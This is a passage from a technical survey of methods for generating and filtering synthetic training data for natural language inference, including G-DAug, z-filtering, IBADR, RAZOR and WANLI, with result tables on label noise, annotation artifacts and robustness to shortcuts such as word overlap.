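Here x is the candidate, N is the number of training examples, ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the model's loss on the candidate, ∇L_val is the gradient of its loss on the validation set, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The term −H⁻¹∇ℓ(x)/N approximates how the model's parameters would change if x were added to the training data. Multiplying this term by ∇L_val gives an estimate of the resulting change in validation loss. G-DAug discards every candidate with a positive estimate, since adding it would be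 expected to raise the validation loss.

The remaining examples may still resemble one another. A greedy algorithm therefore builds the final set one example at a time, always adding the candidate that gives the set the most distinct words. (A more elaborate measure, based on distances between sentence embeddings, did slightly worse on WinoGrande.)

Finally, the task model trains on the generated examples and then on the human examples. Recent training tends to influence a neural network more than earlier training, so the second stage should correct some of the errors from the first.

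This procedure raised RoBERTa's average test score on four commonsense datasets from 74.2 to 76.2. Randomly selected generated examples raised it to 75.6, so most of the gain did not depend on the filters. The influence filter beat random selection by 1.0 point on the validation sets, which had guided the filter, but by only 0.2 on the test sets.

Much of G-DAug's benefit seems to come from what GPT-2 learned in pretraining. On a medium-sized version of WinoGrande, examples from the pretrained generator improved accuracy by 3.9 points, while examples from a GPT-2 trained from scratch improved it by 0.2. G-DAug therefore appears to pass knowledge from one model to another, which is a different aim from balancing labels.

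### A small test on SNLI

For NLI, Yang and colleagues used one generator instead of three. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on text that gave the premise, then the label, then the hypothesis, so that it learned to write a hypothesis to fit a requested label. They added 100,000 generated pairs to the human training data, which was 3,000 SNLI pairs (1,000 premises with one hypothesis for each label).

The table gives results for RoBERTa-large, in percent. The synonym test replaces about a tenth of the words with synonyms. TextFooler replaces important words until the model changes its answer, and its column gives the share of examples on which TextFooler failed to change the answer. NLI Diagnostics is a separate NLI test set.

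| Generated examples added | SNLI test | Synonym test | TextFooler failures | NLI Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | 77.5 | 17.0 | 56.7 |
| Random selection | 89.0 | 78.6 | 17.7 | 57.4 |
| Influence filter | 88.7 | 78.6 | 18.0 | 56.9 |
| Diversity selection | 89.0 | 79.4 | 19.0 | 57.7 |
| Influence filter, then diversity | 88.7 | 78.7 | 16.7 | 57.6 |

Adding 33 times as many generated examples as human ones raised test accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the influence filter skewed the balance of labels. This may explain why the two versions with the filter gained least, but the two without it also gained little. There was also little room for improvement, since RoBERTa trained on all of SNLI did only about three points better in Liu and colleagues' tests.

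Back-translation, which rewords a text by translating it into another language and back, scored 81.0% on the synonym test, higher than every version of G-DAug. But it lowered the score on NLI Diagnostics to 54.0%, so a model can evidently get better at handling reworded sentences without getting better at inference.

### Changing the labels

Yang and colleagues kept the generated questions but changed their labels to test whether the labels mattered or the model only benefited from seeing more text of the right kind. They ran this test on WinoGrande-L, which has 10,234 human-written training questions, and on CommonsenseQA, but not on SNLI. The table gives validation accuracy (%).

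| Labels of the generated examples | WinoGrande-L | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| No generated examples | 75.9 | 77.1 |
| From the generators | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| Assigned at random | 66.8 | 77.1 |
| From the task model | 77.7 | 77.7 |

Random labels lowered the score on WinoGrande-L by 9.1 points. G-DAug trains on human examples last, so the damage remained even after training on more than 10,000 correctly labeled examples. On CommonsenseQA, random labels removed the benefit of augmentation but did no further harm. The two human training sets are about the same size, so size does not explain the difference.

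Most of the gain on WinoGrande-L came from relabelling, since the generators' own labels added only 0.3 points. On CommonsenseQA, the generators' labels worked slightly better than the task model's. A relabelling model can correct a generator only where it is more reliable than the generator. Neither experiment measured how often the generators' or the task model's labels were right.

On WinoGrande-L, training on generated and human examples in separate stages improved accuracy by 1.8 points. Mixing them gave no improvement, and mixing them with less weight on the generated examples improved accuracy by 0.7 points. Studies that simply mix noisy generated data with human data may therefore underestimate how much the generated data can help.

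### Human corrections

Three annotators rated the generated CommonsenseQA questions from 1 (nonsensical) to 4 (coherent and fluent). They gave 74% of the questions an acceptable rating of 3 or 4. "What country does a cow go to make a milk run?" was among the failures.

The annotators then tried to answer the 1,027 acceptable questions. For 55.3% of them, the annotators could not pick a single correct answer and had to edit the options, so only about a third of all the generated questions were usable as written. Bad writing, the usual complaint about generated text, affected a quarter of the generated questions, fewer than unusable answer options did.

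Adding the corrected questions to the human training data gave 78.1% validation accuracy. G-DAug achieved about the same with roughly 50 times as many uncorrected questions. This ratio is imprecise because both methods improved on the baseline by only one point, or about 12 validation questions. The annotators also removed bad questions in addition to fixing answers, and Yang and colleagues did not compare the result with adding 1,027 ordinary human-written questions. The experiment therefore supports checking generated data, but it does not show how much correct labels alone contribute.

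Ashok and May (2024) later found a similar ratio with stronger models in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*. They had GPT-3.5 write claims and labels for given evidence, then trained Llama-3-8B on different mixtures of generated and human examples. On WANLI, an NLI dataset, they estimated that 200 human examples improved accuracy as much as about 17,000 additional generated ones. The median estimate for FEVER was only 237, because accuracy on that dataset had stopped rising. These figures come from a curve fitted to the results for generated data, so they indicate only the rough scale.

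A language model wrote most of the "human" examples in WANLI, and people then revised or labelled them. Human authorship alone therefore cannot explain WANLI's advantage over the purely generated data. Human checking may partly explain it, but the two sets also differ in how the models wrote them.

When Ashok and May kept the size of the training set fixed, they could replace up to 90% of the human examples with generated ones and lose only a little performance on most datasets. Performance fell most sharply when they replaced the last 10%. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including just 125 human examples reliably gave better results than using generated data alone. A project that can check only a few hundred examples therefore still has good reason to do so.

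Unchecked examples also stop helping as human data accumulate. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compared generated and human-labelled examples for text classification in several languages. Llama-3.1-8B learned about as much from either kind up to about 100 examples. After that, human data continued to help while the benefit of generated data levelled off, and with 400 examples the gap reached 10% in low-resource languages. This fits G-DAug's results on WinoGrande, where augmentation helped most with the smallest training sets.

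### Noise in newer generated data

Later experiments separate wrong labels from bad writing. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) corrupted the training data for three language models on purpose. In sentiment classification, typing errors and grammatical mistakes changed accuracy by less than half a point. Reversing labels was much more harmful:

| Share of labels reversed | GPT-2 | Qwen2-0.5B | Llama-2-7B |
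|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| 20% | 90.7 | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| 30% | 88.8 | 81.6 | 95.1 |
| 40% | 75.5 | 57.7 | 85.1 |

Llama-2 scores higher at 30% than on clean data, so individual results are not very reliable. The overall pattern suggests that clumsy but correctly labelled text, such as CrossAug's "took place less than 10 days in Arizona", is a small problem compared with an edit that fails to change the meaning. It also suggests that models tolerate a moderate number of random errors. This is consistent with *MiniCheck*, whose generated examples improved a fact-checking model even though about a fifth of the labels were disputed.

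But a generator's mistakes are systematic. For example, it may repeatedly label a probable inference as an entailment, and a model can learn that mistake as a rule. The 2026 experiments did not test systematic errors or include NLI.

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, tested a filter against wrong labels in NLI. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI pairs and replaced up to 15% of them with pairs that the same model had written. In the simpler version, each premise was one sentence. In the more complex version, it had four sentences, and the hypothesis had to draw on more than one of them. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each pair eight times, and the filter kept only pairs for which all eight labels agreed. (The next section covers confidence filters, which serve a similar purpose.)

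Filtering the complex examples raised average accuracy on six difficult NLI test sets from 58.6% to 60.9%. The model trained on human examples alone scored 59.6%, so adding the complex examples lowered accuracy by 1 point without the filter and raised it by 1.3 points with it. On five easier test sets, they improved accuracy by about three points with or without the filter. Filtering a collection of simpler generated pairs barely changed accuracy on either group of test sets, probably because few of their labels were wrong.

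Almost all of the average 2.3-point gain came from two of the six difficult sets, mainly one that tests implied meanings, where accuracy rose by 11 points. On WANLI, accuracy fell by 2.4 points. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.8% on the difficult sets without any fine-tuning, so even the filtered data recovered only part of the accuracy lost by fine-tuning on SNLI.

An example can pass the filter for agreement between repeated answers even when the model gives it the same wrong label all eight times. When Stacey and colleagues checked 50 of the complex examples by hand, they still disputed 12% of the labels, compared with 4% for the simple examples and 4% for SNLI. The complex examples were nevertheless more useful on difficult tests.

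Their experiments with human-written SNLI pairs show the same trade-off. Adding pairs about which the model was uncertain improved accuracy on the difficult sets by 1.5 points, although the researchers disputed 24% of the labels. Adding pairs that the model got wrong brought no improvement, and the researchers disputed 54% of those labels. Removing every doubtful example would therefore have removed some of the most useful ones.

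Using another model as the judge also introduces errors. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 90 people and 15 models judge whether edits by language models had changed the correct label of examples from three datasets, including SNLI. Even the best model judges differed from people by an average of 22.8 percentage points in the share of labels judged to have changed. People judged that every sampled SNLI edit had changed the label, while the models detected between 38% and 86% of these changes, depending on the judge and the editing model. A filter based on these judges would therefore have discarded many valid examples. For film reviews, the models mostly made the opposite error, so a filter would have kept invalid edits.

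BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the same datasets, were among the most accurate classifiers on ordinary test data, but their judgments of the edits often matched human judgments poorly. G-DAug's relabelling step may have the same problem, because it also relies on a classifier fine-tuned on the original data. Wang and colleagues found that labels from judges closer to human opinion tended to produce better task models. However, their test counted any change of label as a success, so an edit meant to produce a contradiction still passed if it produced a neutral pair.

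Relabelling with a language model is not a safe substitute either. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on language-model labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels, and less consistent from one training run to the next. The worst case was a product categorisation task, where accuracy was 96.3% with human labels and 66.1% with labels from a 3-billion-parameter model. Using larger models to label the data did not remove the inconsistency between runs.

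### Robustness tests that leave the shortcut in place

Yang and colleagues mention annotation artifacts as one reason to look beyond human-written data, but none of their tests measures these artifacts. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "nobody" can pass the synonym test without using the premise, because replacing other words with synonyms leaves the shortcut intact. TextFooler measures how easily word changes alter the model's answer, not whether the answer depended on both texts. NLI Diagnostics is the closest to a challenge set, but a one-point gain on it does not show which shortcut, if any, became weaker. A hypothesis-only classifier, SNLI-hard or HANS could have shown this, and all of them existed by 2019.

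There are also reasons to expect G-DAug to preserve a shortcut. Its SNLI generator writes each hypothesis to fit a given label, as the crowd workers did, and may have learned their wording habits. Relabelling may not help, because the task model was trained on the same human data and may use the same shortcut to assign labels.

The influence filter could even strengthen the bias. Suppose the generator writes the hypothesis "Nobody is in the street" for a premise about an empty street, and correctly labels it an entailment. Debiasing needs counter-examples like this one. But if hypotheses containing "nobody" are nearly always labelled contradictions in the validation set, learning from the example may raise the validation loss, in which case the filter will discard it. Training on the human data last could also restore any shortcut that the generated data had weakened. Yang and colleagues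 did not test for either effect, and neither would have lowered accuracy on the SNLI test set, which contains the same artifacts.

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, directly measured reliance on a shortcut. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MNLI and had it write 1.8 million new examples to fit requested labels. They did not filter or relabel these examples. They then took classifiers already trained on different amounts of MNLI, trained them further on either generated or original examples, and tested them on HANS.

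The generated data was expected to make classifiers rely more on the word-overlap shortcut, but it had no consistent effect. Accuracy rose on MNLI and fell on HANS in only one of six settings, which started with a classifier trained on 20,000 MNLI examples. The original data usually raised HANS accuracy more than the generated data did, or lowered it less. For classifiers with little earlier training, enough generated data improved MNLI accuracy about as much as original data did.

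Zhang and Pavlick also counted the examples in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise:

| Source | Examples | Share with full overlap | Entailments among those with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI training data | 391,722 | 0.6% | 89.9% |
| Generated | 1,819,813 | 1.5% | 91.7% |

The correlation between full overlap and entailment was slightly stronger in the generated data than in MNLI, and the generator produced full-overlap examples more than twice as often as people had. When the researchers selected generated data in which every entailment had full overlap and no other example did, accuracy on the HANS examples that break the shortcut fell towards zero. The ordinary generated data was far less extreme, but it was imbalanced in the same direction as MNLI and so could not correct the problem.

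## Training experiments with generated data filtered against measured bias

In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022), Wu and colleagues, unlike Zhang and Pavlick, selected generated examples that go against the correlations in SNLI and MNLI. They measured these correlations with the z-statistic from *Competency Problems*.

### Writing examples that fit their labels

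Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large to generate a premise, a label and a hypothesis, in that order. Putting the hypothesis first or the label last worked less well.

Many of the generated examples had wrong labels. To reduce these errors, the researchers added *unlikelihood training*, which penalises the generator for writing text that fits the wrong label. They paired each human-written premise and hypothesis with an incorrect label and added this penalty to the training loss:

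−λ · Σₜ log(1 − p(hₜ | premise, wrong label, h₁ … hₜ₋₁)),

where hₜ is word t of the hypothesis and λ is 0.5. Suppose the premise describes a man running and the hypothesis is "The man is asleep". If the generator gives "asleep" a probability of 0.6 when the label is entailment, the word adds −log 0.4, about 0.92, to the sum. At a probability of 0.05 it adds only 0.05. Training therefore makes the choice of words depend more on the label.

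Wu and colleagues then applied a *confidence filter* to the generated examples. They trained RoBERTa-large on the original dataset and kept an example only if this classifier gave its label a probability above 0.95. They report that most of the rejected examples were ungrammatical or had the wrong label.

BERT-base trained on 549,000 generated examples that passed this filter, with no human-written ones, scored 88.6% on SNLI and 80.4% on SNLI-hard. Trained on the same number of unfiltered examples, it scored 75.4% and 76.1%. Unlikelihood training alone had therefore left many bad examples in the data.

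### z-filtering on a small batch

Wu and colleagues listed features that should not reveal the label in NLI:

- single words and pairs of adjacent words, counted separately for the premise and the hypothesis;
- the length of the hypothesis, and its length relative to the premise;
- the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise;
- the label that a hypothesis-only BERT-base classifier predicts.

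*z-filtering* builds a dataset in batches. Before each batch, it calculates z for every feature and label in the examples kept so far and lists the 20 features with the highest z for each label. It then rejects any new example that has a feature on the list for its label.

A small invented case shows the effect. Suppose each list holds one feature instead of 20. Among the examples kept so far, "nobody" occurs in 30 hypotheses, 21 of them contradictions, which gives z = 4.26. "Sleeping" occurs in 60, of which 35 are contradictions, so its z is 4.11. "Nobody" is therefore on the list for contradiction. Suppose that "outdoors" is on the list for entailment. The next batch has five examples:

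| New hypothesis | Label | Listed feature for that label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is in the street | entailment | outdoors | keep |
| Nobody is playing | contradiction | nobody | reject |
| The man is sleeping | contradiction | nobody | keep |
| The children are outdoors | entailment | outdoors | reject |
| The women are outdoors | contradiction | nobody | keep |

The filter rejects "nobody" in a contradiction but accepts it in an entailment, the counter-example that debiasing needs. "Nobody" now occurs 31 times, 21 of them in contradictions, and its z falls to 4.06. "Sleeping" occurs 61 times, 36 of them in contradictions, and its z rises to 4.26. In the next batch, the filter will reject contradictions with "sleeping" and accept those with "nobody".

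Because the filter always acts on the strongest correlations, the top values end up nearly equal. In one of the finished versions of SNLI, the five highest values for each label were between 15.2 and 17.5. In the original they had ranged from about 53 to 436, with the prediction of the hypothesis-only classifier far ahead of any word. (A dummy feature present in every example keeps the labels balanced, since its z rises when one label becomes too common.)

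A z of 16.9 is still well above Gardner and colleagues' cutoff of about 5, but in a dataset this large it corresponds to a weak correlation. If the hypothesis-only classifier predicts contradiction for a third of the 928,000 examples, about 35% of those predictions are correct, compared with 33% if there were no correlation. A new hypothesis-only classifier might do better by learning patterns that the old one did not use.

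### How much bias the generator inherited

When Wu and colleagues applied z-filtering to the output of a generator trained on SNLI, the filter rejected about 85% of the examples. The generator had learned SNLI's artifacts along with the task. They warn that adding such data without a bias filter would strengthen the spurious correlations.

That 85% is partly due to the filter's strictness. The same procedure rejected 77% of SNLI's human-written examples, keeping 127,000 of 549,000, so the generated text seems to have been as biased as the original or somewhat more so. The comparison is rough because z grows with the number of examples, and because the generated examples had already passed the confidence filter, which used a classifier trained on SNLI and may have removed some of the less biased examples.

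The inherited bias also did not visibly harm the task model. BERT-base scored 80.3% on SNLI-hard after training on SNLI alone, and 80.9% when the researchers added about 590,000 examples from this generator without z-filtering. The difference is about as large as the variation between runs. This fits Zhang and Pavlick's later result on HANS. A model that already relies on a shortcut may not change much when it trains on more examples containing that shortcut.

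### Retraining the generator

Discarding 85% of the output is wasteful, so Wu and colleagues also trained the generator to write less biased text. They used z-filtering to split the original dataset into accepted and rejected examples, then fine-tuned the generator further on both. They used ordinary training for the accepted examples and unlikelihood training for the words that caused the rejections, because penalising every word in a rejected example had led to ungrammatical text. In a rejected contradiction such as "Nobody is outside", training lowers the probability of "nobody" and raises that of the other words as usual.

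The researchers then sampled five million examples from the retrained SNLI generator. Based on the dataset sizes they report, about two million passed the confidence filter, and z-filtering accepted about 808,000 of those. The z-filtering rejection rate had fallen from 85% to about 60%, so most of the text still carried one of the listed correlations, even after training aimed at removing them.

### Three ways of merging the data

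Wu and colleagues tried three ways of combining the human-written and generated examples:

- Z-Aug keeps the whole original dataset and starts z-filtering from it, so the filter accepts generated examples that offset the original correlations.
- Par-Z filters the original and generated data separately and then combines what remains.
- Seq-Z filters the original data and starts from the surviving part when it filters the generated data.

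Z-Aug keeps all the original bias and is meant to outweigh it, while Par-Z and Seq-Z discard most of the human-written data. For SNLI, Z-Aug contains 1.14 million examples and the other two contain about 930,000 each.

The table gives accuracy (%) for BERT-base trained on versions of SNLI for the two SNLI columns and on versions of MNLI for the rest. The last row uses Seq-Z for SNLI and Z-Aug for MNLI.

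| Training data and method | SNLI | SNLI-hard | MNLI, matched | MNLI-hard, matched | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.45 | 80.34 | 84.11 | 75.88 | 54.36 |
| Z-Aug | 90.67 | 81.78 | 85.12 | 78.60 | 62.57 |
| Par-Z | 88.11 | 82.81 | 83.27 | 79.19 | 65.11 |
| Seq-Z | 88.08 | 82.82 | 83.41 | 79.19 | 67.69 |
| Original, with PoE | 90.25 | 82.92 | 84.69 | 77.54 | 63.40 |
| Debiased, with PoE | 87.65 | 84.48 | 85.38 | 80.03 | 68.75 |

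Seq-Z raised the score on SNLI-hard by 2.5 points but lowered the score on ordinary SNLI by 2.4. Z-Aug had a smaller gain on SNLI-hard but no loss on ordinary SNLI, and it raised both the ordinary and hard scores on MNLI. The gains on HANS are the largest, up to 13 points, but also the least certain, because the standard deviation over five runs was 2.6 points for the original data, 3.5 for Seq-Z and 5.9 for Z-Aug.

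The hard subsets favor this method because they consist of examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and such a classifier's prediction is one of the features that z-filtering balances. In Z-Aug, that prediction starts at the top of every feature list, so at first the filter accepts only examples that the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The features also include word overlap, the shortcut that HANS was built to test, although none of the training examples came from HANS's templates.

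Across seven tests for different weaknesses, Seq-Z raised BERT's average from 71.2% to 75.4%, though nearly half of that gain came from one test, HANS. Swapping premises and hypotheses, the best of the simple augmentation methods in the comparison, averaged 73.6%. Seq-Z made no difference on a set of stress tests with spelling errors, added negations and similar changes.

Product of experts (PoE) with the original data did as well as Seq-Z on SNLI-hard, without the drop in score on SNLI. Combining PoE with the debiased data gave the highest scores on the challenge sets, so the two methods seem to correct partly different errors. But Wu and colleagues ran each PoE model only once and chose its two settings from 42 combinations separately for each evaluation set, so the PoE scores are probably a little too high.

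The gains were smaller for stronger models. The debiased data improved RoBERTa-base by an average of 2.3 points across five challenge tests, RoBERTa-large by 1.2 and ALBERT-xxlarge by 1.1. The two larger models gained at most 0.6 points on MNLI-hard, and most of their improvement was on HANS and SNLI-hard.

A second team, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), reached a similar result for RoBERTa-large in *WANLI*, where they added the Z-Aug examples to MNLI as a baseline for their own dataset. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 80.5% on HANS and from 52.7% to 57.7% on a set of converted question-answering examples, but fell from 68.5% to 66.4% on NLI Diagnostics. The average gain across their nine test sets was 0.9 points.

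### Which steps produced the gain

Wu and colleagues also trained BERT-base on SNLI data from which they had left out parts of the method.

| Training data | Examples | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 549,000 | 90.45 | 80.34 |
| z-filtered SNLI only | 127,000 | 84.93 | 80.52 |
| SNLI plus ordinary generator, no z-filter | 1,142,000 | 90.67 | 80.85 |
| SNLI plus retrained generator, no z-filter | 1,142,000 | 90.72 | 81.45 |
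| Z-Aug | 1,142,000 | 90.67 | 81.78 |
| Seq-Z with ordinary generator | 549,000 | 88.15 | 82.20 |
| Seq-Z with retrained generator | 549,000 | 87.59 | 82.35 |

Dataset size does not explain the result, because Seq-Z still gained two points on SNLI-hard with the same number of examples as SNLI. Filtering with RoBERTa-large does not explain it either. A small model can improve by learning from data that a larger one has checked, but the examples from the ordinary generator had passed the same check and raised the score by only half a point.

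For Seq-Z, the choice of generator hardly mattered because z-filtering removed the bias in either case. Retraining the generator mainly saves computing time. For Z-Aug, the generator seems to matter more than the filter. Adding text from the retrained generator without z-filtering produced most of the gain, and z-filtering added another 0.3 points, less than the variation between runs.

Filtering the human-written data without adding any examples left the SNLI-hard score unchanged and lowered the SNLI score by 5.5 points. This supports augmentation over deletion, because the 127,000 examples left after filtering have weak correlations but are too few, and the generator supplies more.

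### Biases that nobody listed

z-filtering can only act on features in the list. The hypothesis-only classifier makes Wu and colleagues' list broader than a list of words, but it covers only patterns within the hypothesis. Word overlap is the only listed feature that compares the words of the two texts.

A different generator may also introduce its own biases. *FinNLI* (2025), a benchmark for financial text, applied z-filtering to pairs written by Llama. The words "may", "might", "influence" and "factors" were strongly correlated with the neutral label, which suggests that Llama often wrote speculative statements as neutral hypotheses. The filter weakened these correlations but did not remove them all. Classifiers scored lower on the filtered pairs, probably because many of the rejected pairs were easy to classify from the wording alone.

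Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *IBADR*, replaced the list with a learned score. They trained GPT-2-large on a small random sample, 2,000 examples for NLI and 500 for FEVER. So little training is enough to pick up easy patterns but not the task itself. If this weak model gives the correct label of an example a high probability, the example probably contains a shortcut. The method then repeats five steps:

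1. Score every example in a pool, which at first contains only the original training data.
2. Sort the pool by score and divide it into five equal groups, from least to most biased.
3. Fine-tune a second GPT-2-large to write an example when given a label and a group number.
4. Request 200,000 examples from the two least biased groups, and apply a confidence filter like Wu and colleagues'.
5. Add the remaining examples to the pool and update the weak model on a new sample from it.

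After five rounds, the task model trains on the whole pool. For MNLI this means about a million examples, 393,000 of them original.

Asking the generator only for the least biased group produced repetitive text, often a premise that negates the hypothesis with "not". The weak model gave such pairs low scores, so the generator learned to write them, and the correction for one shortcut was starting to create another. Choosing at random between two groups and updating the weak model both reduced the problem. HANS accuracy was 71.7% with both measures and 67.8% with neither.

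The table shows the accuracy (%) of BERT-base when trained on the original data and when trained on IBADR's data. The Scramble Test is a challenge set that tests whether models trained on SNLI rely on word-overlap shortcuts.

| Test set | Original data | IBADR | IBADR with PoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 83.87 | 85.17 | 85.11 |
| HANS | 61.22 | 71.67 | 73.80 |
| SNLI | 90.61 | 90.32 | 90.79 |
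| Scramble Test | 72.74 | 92.31 | 94.76 |
| FEVER | 87.06 | 89.61 | 89.23 |
| Symmetric FEVER, version 1 | 56.53 | 70.01 | 70.99 |
| Symmetric FEVER, version 2 | 63.84 | 72.61 | 73.10 |

Although IBADR does not deliberately build contrastive pairs, it scored slightly higher on Symmetric FEVER than CrossAug (68.9%) and, unlike CrossAug, improved accuracy on ordinary FEVER. Wang and colleagues did not test IBADR on Adversarial FEVER or Fool Me Twice.

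IBADR scored 71.7% on HANS, four points above Seq-Z, but Seq-Z improved more over its baseline. Plain BERT scored 61.2% in Wang and colleagues' IBADR experiments and 54.4% in Wu and colleagues' Seq-Z experiments. The results for larger models are easier to compare because Wang and colleagues trained on both datasets themselves. RoBERTa-large scored 76.4% on HANS with the original data, 77.9% with z-filtered data and 81.7% with IBADR's data. For RoBERTa-base, IBADR led by less than a point. The z-filtered data also lowered accuracy on ordinary MNLI in these runs. Par-Z and Seq-Z have this effect but Z-Aug does not, so the comparison probably left out Z-Aug, the version that suits MNLI best.

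Without the group numbers, the generated examples raised HANS accuracy by only two points, to 63.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking the generator for less biased text. The first 10,000 generated examples produced more than half of the total gain, raising HANS accuracy to 67.1%, and examples beyond about 600,000 brought no further improvement. Using LLaMA-7B as the generator instead of GPT-2-large added one point.

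The weak model may give an example a low score because the example contradicts a shortcut or because its label is wrong. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) shows that a model's loss can fail to separate these two cases. A generator that imitates low-scoring examples may therefore also imitate labelling errors. IBADR relies on its confidence filter to catch these errors, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong labels probably remain.

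### Rewriting the original examples

Two later methods replace biased examples instead of adding new ones. *RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) scores each example by which words it contains and where they appear, and uses the score to select the examples that look least like those with other labels. GPT-3.5 rewrites them, a second query checks that the label still holds, and the version with the lowest score replaces the original. For FEVER, GPT-3.5 rewrites only the claim.

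In a sample of 500 claims, rewriting removed about 40% of the occurrences of "no" and "not", although the method had no list of suspicious words. BERT's accuracy on Adversarial FEVER rose from 64.1% to 66.7%, while CrossAug reached 63.6% and PoE 65.2%. The standard deviations were between one and three points, so these differences are suggestive at best.

Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested a debiasing method on Llama-3.1-8B in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*. The method automatically identifies biased features from the errors of a fine-tuned model, then has the same model rewrite examples until every answer is about equally common with each value of a feature, which corresponds to a z near zero. Accuracy rose from 69.4% to 72.3% on HANS and from 71.2% to 75.2% on SNLI, which was not in the training data, while accuracy on MNLI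 fell from 84.3% to 83.8%. An adapted version of RAZOR reached 70.1% on HANS. These gains are similar to those for RoBERTa-large and much smaller than those for BERT.

### Confidence filters can reject the counter-examples

Like G-DAug's influence filter, Wu and colleagues' confidence filter may discard useful counter-examples, because its classifier was trained on the biased dataset that the method is meant to correct. If the classifier associates "nobody" with contradiction, it may assign a probability of only 0.6 to the correct label of an entailment pair containing that word, which is too low for the pair to pass. The same association makes the filter more likely to keep the pair if the generator wrongly labels it a contradiction.

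No experiment has measured how often this happens, but related results suggest that it does. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that abstain when uncertain. They trained BERT on MNLI and grouped the test examples by label and by whether they contained a negation word. Accuracy was 65% for the worst group and 77% for the second-worst. When BERT classified only the half of the examples it was most confident about, accuracy rose to 95% for the second-worst group but only to 75% for the worst. Confidence was thus a much poorer sign of correctness in the group where the negation shortcut fails.

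An example cannot pass a threshold of 0.95 if the classifier gives another label a higher probability. A filter based on this BERT model would therefore reject at least 35% of the correctly labelled examples in the worst group.

Wu and colleagues' RoBERTa-large was a better judge, but the same reasoning applies. Trained on SNLI, it scored 83.6% on SNLI-hard, so as a filter it would reject at least 16% of such examples. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa-large scored 92.9% on SNLI's ordinary development set, which implies a minimum of 7%. Examples that go against the hypothesis shortcut would thus be about twice as likely to fail for this reason. (Some test labels are wrong, so part of each figure reflects justified rejections.)

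The filter was still useful, since training without it led to a 13-point loss on SNLI. Enough counter-examples passed the filter for z-filtering to build a more balanced dataset. But RoBERTa-large could already classify these examples with high confidence. This may be one reason the data helped BERT-base more than RoBERTa-large, although larger models also had less room to improve.

Repeating the process could add to the problem. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied generators retrained repeatedly on their own output after a verifier filters it. In their linear model, filtering helps at first by removing noise, but the generator gradually converges on the verifier's assumptions, including any errors in them. A stricter verifier changes only how quickly this happens. Their experiments with images and text also showed early gains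 followed by a plateau. IBADR runs for only five rounds and keeps the original data in its pool, so it probably stops well before that point.

Work on question answering, where these filters were common earlier, offers some ways to reduce the loss. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) found that a filter of this kind discarded questions with good answers. Generating two questions for each answer, so that one was more likely to survive, improved the final model by about a point. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) found that counting how many of six models gave the expected answer worked much better than using a model's confidence. Agreement between models helps less when all six have learned the same shortcut from the same data.

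*DISCO* (2022) filters edited NLI examples by how much the edit raises a classifier's probability for the new label, so an edit can pass even if the final probability is not high. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* requires a unanimous verdict from a panel of language-model judges. These judges did not learn the task from the biased dataset alone, but *Truth or Twist?* found that they make errors of their own.

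*WANLI* reverses the rule and keeps the examples for which a classifier's predictions are least stable. Liu and colleagues saved copies of RoBERTa-large at several points during its training on MNLI, and selected the generated examples whose label probabilities varied most between copies. They argue that the probabilities vary for counter-examples to a shortcut because a model takes longer to learn them. The probabilities can also vary for examples with no clear answer, so the classifier's predictions are no guide to the label. Two people reviewed and labeled each selected example.

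## Training experiments with NLI examples written by prompted large language models

Wu and colleagues had to fine-tune GPT-2 on a large labelled dataset before it could write new examples, and GPT-2 also learned the dataset's artifacts. Larger language models can write NLI examples when prompted with an instruction or a few examples. The first experiments with these models, in 2022, used GPT-3. Those experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but later work still follows their approaches of writing new pairs and editing existing premises.

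### WANLI: GPT-3 writes and people label

To build WANLI, Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI and selected the quarter of the examples for which the model's confidence in the correct label varied most during training. For each of these, they found the four examples with the same label that were closest to it in the model's internal representation. Such neighbours tend to share a kind of reasoning rather than a topic. They then prompted GPT-3 Curie, the second-largest GPT-3 model, with all five examples to write new ones in the same pattern.

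In one MNLI example, a 5 percent probability that a part is defect-free entails a 95 percent chance of a defect. Given this example and its neighbours, GPT-3 wrote the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied", which the premise entails by the same arithmetic.

Liu and colleagues filtered the output as described in the previous section, but had crowd workers assign the labels instead of relying on GPT-3. Two workers labelled each of 118,724 examples and could also revise or reject them. The finished dataset has 107,885 examples, only 3.5% of them revised. Liu and colleagues asked for light revisions because, in trials, workers with more freedom had reintroduced familiar artifacts.

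The human labels were essential. The filtered set contained equal numbers of examples for each intended label, but only 15% of the examples in the finished dataset are contradictions, so workers can have accepted at most about 41% of the intended contradictions as contradictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had difficulty writing contradictions because its training text was mostly coherent.

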